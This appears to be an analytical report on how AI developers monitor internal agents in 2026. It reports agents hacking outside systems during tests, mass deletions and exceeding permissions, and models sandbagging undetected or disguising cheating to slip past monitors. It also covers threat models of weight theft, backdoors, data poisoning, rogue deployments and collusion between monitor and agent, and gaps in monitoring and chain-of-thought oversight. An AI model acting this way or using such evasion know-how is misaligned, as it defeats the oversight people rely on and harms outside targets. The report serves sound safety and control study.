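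Network activity can provide some of that evidence. If an evaluation is supposed to have no internet access, any successful outside connection is a fault, whatever the agent believes about it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check for internet access before every test and to monitor network activity as well as the model's thinking and actions. It also ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations. In runs inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems, though models had used several configuration mistakes.

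Such behaviour came to light sooner in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported it publicly on 4 August, a week after the test ended. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets without authorisation. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

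Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta, too, disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Missing coverage and mistaken judgement

Most of the known misses come from missing coverage:

| Incident | Transcripts kept? | Misalignment monitor at the time | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mass deletions by Mythos Preview | Yes | Flagged both, but a later stage dropped them | Not the monitoring pipeline |
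| Mass deletion by an unmonitored agent | No | None | The deletion itself |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Yes | None on the evaluation | A security alert about other activity, eight days after the first data left Hugging Face |
| First three known intrusions by Claude models | Yes | At most, a sample reviewed afterwards | A search after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest of them |
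| Fourth known intrusion by a Claude model | Yes | At most, a sample reviewed afterwards | Gathering transcripts for METR, about seven months later |

Gaps in coverage are also easier to fix than errors in a monitor's judgement. A developer can list its evaluations, training runs and internal tools and connect each one to a monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both widened their monitoring within weeks of the July incidents. Improving a monitor's judgement takes longer because staff first have to discover what it gets wrong. The Mythos 5 case is useful for finding such errors because Anthropic had the full transcript and could run a new monitor on it.

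The failure at OpenAI was different because people investigated the alarms that tools raised but underestimated what they had found. More coverage would have given them more alarms, but they also needed clear instructions about when to stop a test and whom to tell. OpenAI has since begun to write those instructions.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a wider collection of cases and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases if developers had applied it.

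The evidence that monitoring "could have caught" these incidents is good as far as the records go, but a monitor can misinterpret even an intact transcript. Anthropic's new offline monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident although its transcript was complete. METR's list is also unlikely to include an agent that erased its tracks, because METR can only list incidents that someone has discovered.

The same selection effect probably makes missing coverage look like a larger share of the problem than it is. Suppose agents cause 20 harmful events, ten in traffic that no monitor reads and ten in monitored traffic, where the monitor misses four. After a public scare, the developer searches the unmonitored transcripts and finds eight of the ten events. It doesn't search the monitored transcripts again because it thinks they have been checked. It learns of only one of the four events missed there, because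 of the damage that event does. The known misses are then eight from missing coverage and one from monitor error, but the true numbers are ten and four.

The incidents in the table were also conspicuous. Agents deleted other people's jobs or broke into outside organisations, and even the least obvious intrusions left searchable signs of internet access. But an agent that weakened a safety experiment by choosing a poor comparison would not delete anything or contact an outside system. If the monitor accepted the agent's explanation, nobody would have an obvious reason to reread the transcript.

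## How deployed monitoring differs from what control research asks for

Control researchers want safeguards that hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Most of the misbehaving agents that came to light in 2026 were trying to finish a task, and many wrote openly about what they were doing. A model trying to avoid detection would be harder to catch, and the developers do not claim that their monitoring would reliably catch it.

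In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined six ways in which the model could do serious harm from inside the company. For each, it rated how much reassurance came from evidence that the model would not try, and how much came from monitoring:

| What the model might do | Evidence that it would not try | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Do poor work across safety research | Moderate | Weak |
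| Undermine particular safety projects | Moderate | Moderate |
| Plant backdoors in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poison the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak |
| Copy its own weights out of the company | Moderate | Weak |
| Run an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company | Weak for starting one, moderate for using it to do harm | Weak |

Anthropic also counted other protections, such as people checking important results. Control researchers in effect set aside the middle column and ask whether everything else is enough. Because monitoring was rated weak for four of the six, Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was very low depended heavily on the model's apparent good intentions. That is a reasonable way to argue about one model, but Anthropic points out that alignment is very sensitive to the details of training, so the company may have to make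 the argument again for each new model.

OpenAI has the same priorities. It says the model's own alignment is the main way to avoid harm and that nothing can substitute for it. It values monitoring mainly for showing how models misbehave.

### What deployed monitoring takes for granted

Most review of internal agents happens after they have acted, which assumes that staff can undo the damage. Anthropic accepts that this kind of offline monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible harm. A model trying to defeat the safeguards would have good reason to prefer such harm. Anthropic said that catching a model stealing weights would arguably reduce risk more than a successful theft would increase it. That argument depends on Anthropic's doubt that the model could do much damage outside the company, so it gets weaker as models improve.

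Random sampling works even against an agent that knows about it, so reading only a sample of the traffic is a less serious departure from control research than leaving gaps that an agent could predict. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, Anthropic still admitted in its August report that there were simple ways to disable its monitoring. Anthropic relies on its models not knowing about them, which it calls security by obscurity.

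It also relies on the models having no chance to practise. In a test of its training monitor, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to disguise examples of cheating that the monitor reliably caught. With a single attempt, the model never brought a case below the level Anthropic would treat as severe. With repeated attempts and feedback from the monitor, it succeeded in about 40% of cases. Anthropic considers this an unrealistically hard test for the monitor because it doesn't train models against it.

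Anthropic keeps its monitors separate from training. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a separate test that reproduces it, then write training data that resembles neither the test nor the original case. This reduces the risk of teaching a model to pass the monitor, but some information from the monitors still reaches training because their findings influence what Anthropic trains on next.

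Anthropic also assumes that a complicated plan could not spread among many copies of a model without someone noticing, because the copies would have to communicate in text that people and monitors can read. If the plan reached hundreds of copies over a few days, Anthropic thinks at least one person would probably come across it. The attack on Hugging Face supports only part of this argument, because OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack but did not stop the agents.

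### Monitors from the same family

Both companies monitor their agents mainly with their own models. Anthropic reasons that a model that rarely misbehaves can supervise another if the two fail independently. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one session out of 1,000, and a monitor deliberately ignores harm in one case out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the monitor ignores a harmful session once in a million sessions. If the same unusual text triggers both failures, this happens once in 1,000 sessions.

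Models that learn from one another may not fail independently. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training in reasoning with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned in the same way from still earlier ones. A fault could pass from model to model and end up in both the agent and an older model that monitors it. An older monitor therefore helps more against faults that first appear in the new model than against faults the new model inherited.

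Anthropic's best evidence against collusion comes from researchers who spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without using a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately tampered with a score. This check is useful because it does not depend on another Claude model being honest. But the transcripts did not come from the monitors on everyday internal use, and tens of hours of reading would probably not reveal rare collusion.

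A monitor from another company would be more likely to fail independently of the agent, but the developer would have to show a competitor its internal work. The developer could avoid that by running an openly available model on its own computers, though that model would probably be less capable than the agent.

### Testing the stages together

By April 2026, Anthropic had not tested its whole pipeline on transcripts from someone trying to evade it. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, instructing the model to sabotage reconstructed versions of OpenAI's services, such as access control, without alerting the monitors. For the test, OpenAI built a sensitive monitor that read the full transcript, and Astra almost never got past it. But Astra sometimes kept the production system from giving a case top priority, the level that pages the security team.

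So the weakness was at least partly in deciding what was urgent, as it was when Anthropic's second stage dropped two mass deletions. OpenAI's test measured only the priority the system assigned, not whether staff would then have made the right decision. The response to OpenAI's warnings in June went wrong at the staff's decision.

### What changed between the end of 2025 and late 2026

By the end of 2025, Anthropic (2025) had described how it monitored its internal agents. OpenAI had not, though it must already have been monitoring its coding agents, since it reported five months of results in March 2026.

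| | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal agents | A tenth of most employees' Claude Code actions, reviewed afterwards | Most internal agent use, still reviewed mainly afterwards |
| OpenAI's internal agents | Coding agents, with no public description | All use of tools by Astra models, with staff on call to stop the work |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Mainly sandbox settings, with a sample of transcripts reviewed | A classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run |
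| Anthropic's high-risk training | Offline monitors | A similar blocking classifier, with some environments still paused |

OpenAI also now requires an Astra model to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most staff can run it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied.

These changes bring both companies closer to what control researchers recommend, especially on coverage and speed, but the companies made many of them in response to incidents. Anthropic wrote in August that its earlier monitoring work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Developers who assumed from the start that a model was hostile would have been more likely to cover evaluations early, because evaluations are where they remove safeguards and ask models to carry out attacks.

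### Why monitors need readable reasoning

Wider coverage helps only if the monitor can identify what the agent is doing. For the least visible kinds of harm, the agent's actions may not be enough evidence. For example, its commands might look the same whether it weakened a safety experiment by mistake or on purpose. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought could tell the difference if the agent considered the choice there.

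OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues called monitoring reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

The chain of thought is likely to be informative on difficult tasks because it is part of how the model reaches its answer. A language model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out per token. To carry out a longer series of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

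Anthropic doesn't trust any frontier model to report all of its reasoning, because researchers have found many cases where models leave out unflattering information. But if a topic doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, Anthropic expects the model did little step-by-step thinking about it. As a check, it replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did as well as before. If the model had been hiding useful information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have lowered its score.

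The argument does not cover harm a model can do with little reasoning. Anthropic notes that low-level sandbagging is simple enough that a model probably wouldn't need to write out its reasoning.

### Accidental training on the chain of thought

Rewarding or penalising the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward process.

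A technical error at Anthropic gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

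OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning after it built a system to detect such training and searched past runs. The best independent account is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the faulty grader on 1.5% of the training runs in question. OpenAI found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar result.

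Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The error could still have had a rare but important effect. If the model mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader lowered its reward only in those, the penalty would apply to 15 runs in every million (the review gives 150, apparently a slip in multiplication). A comparison of average scores would not reveal the penalty, but the training is so large that the model could still learn from it to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research tentatively put the chance that the error suppressed this kind of statement at 3%.

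A model that had learned not to mention such a goal might still need to plan a damaging action in writing, where a monitor could catch it. Redwood Research therefore thinks the error harms the evidence about a model's intentions more than it harms monitors' ability to detect an attack. For control research, weaker evidence about intentions is a less serious problem than weaker detection. It matters more for the developers' own safety arguments, which depend heavily on that evidence.

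### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

In research published before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might not last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

The tests measure whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model did, such as whether it cheated on an impossible coding task. The score, called g-mean², is roughly recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that scores 90% on both measures gets 0.81. Monitors scored lower on Astra's reasoning than on that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra writes less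 reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at length, but on some tests its reasoning was still less informative.

A monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding its misbehaviour in one test. A monitor that read everything, as OpenAI's production system does, generally did worse.

OpenAI also tested how well the model can control its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Poor control is reassuring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its plans either. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

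It is uncertain why Astra's control improved. The change happened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning to any significant degree. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were alarmed by Astra's looped architecture, which could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI is also quite confident that the architecture does not explain the change in control. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and whatever the cause, this weakens the argument that a model must write down its plans.

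When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without alerting even monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task. The risk may therefore be limited largely to harm the model can do without writing out its thinking, although the range of tasks that can be done this way is growing.

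Astra's lower monitorability also weakens OpenAI's evidence that it behaves better than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 of its own past coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehavior by Astra and 73 by Sol. If the two had misbehaved equally often and the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's cases, it would have caught only 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely, because serious misbehavior such as deleting data is visible in a model's actions. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

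### The developers' defence

Developers can fairly reply that they don't yet face the adversary that control research assumes. In SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed a harmful side task undetected in only about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, although earlier models almost never did. It also couldn't reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. A model with such limited abilities would probably give itself away before it did serious harm.

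Partial monitoring is also useful against less capable opponents. During early internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes exceeded its permissions or took destructive shortcuts. The company added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, and all the severe incidents it had seen by April involved versions that predated its most effective fixes. The monitors helped find these problems without having to withstand a determined attacker, and staff found some of them themselves.

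Stricter control would slow legitimate work and add to a computing cost that OpenAI already calls significant for Astra. Its main purpose would be to prevent attacks that developers have never seen a model attempt.

However, this defence depends on the models remaining weak in certain ways, and a developer might find out late that they no longer are. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to hide things. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have distorted its results, but in one test Mythos Preview passed over a better answer to look less suspicious. Astra's improvement over Sol shows how much can change from one model to the next.

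Redwood Research argues that developers need reliable procedures before models become dangerous, because mistakes like the accidental grading could be fatal later. Such mistakes also become more likely as companies hand more of AI development to AI systems, which may overlook them or cause them on purpose. Anthropic partly agrees and said in April that its work on safeguards must speed up.

The case for building the safeguards early is stronger, even if today's models could not exploit their absence. Adding a monitor to a new kind of work takes weeks, and finding out what it misses takes longer. If a developer waits until a model can evade its monitors, it will have to do both while already using the model.

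Readable reasoning is the hardest part to replace. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted by The Stack, said that monitoring it "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations. It says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It had not published that limit when it released Astra, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra was to it.

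### Who can check the claims

The broadest outside check so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to find or shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

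METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic did this with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Because current models had to reason in writing on hard tasks, METR thought they would find it very hard to do the same. It made that judgement before OpenAI released Astra.

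The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still withhold or anonymise their own information, and until they approved its use, they could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Its general conclusion is still informative, but readers can't tell from the summary whether Google or Meta monitors its agents better or worse than the other two.

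Other outside checks have been narrower. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Astra often recognised that it was being tested, so Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Redwood Research saw an early draft of OpenAI's account of the grading error, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Even so, Redwood said the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

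Legal duties are mostly limited to assessment and reporting. Besides the regular summaries to a state office, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to tell regulators how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a minimum for monitoring coverage or recall.

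In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could check the sampling rates against the actual systems, or plant an artificial attack without warning the reviewers. How much the public learns from them will depend on who decides what they may publish and whether a company can end the arrangement without disclosing it.
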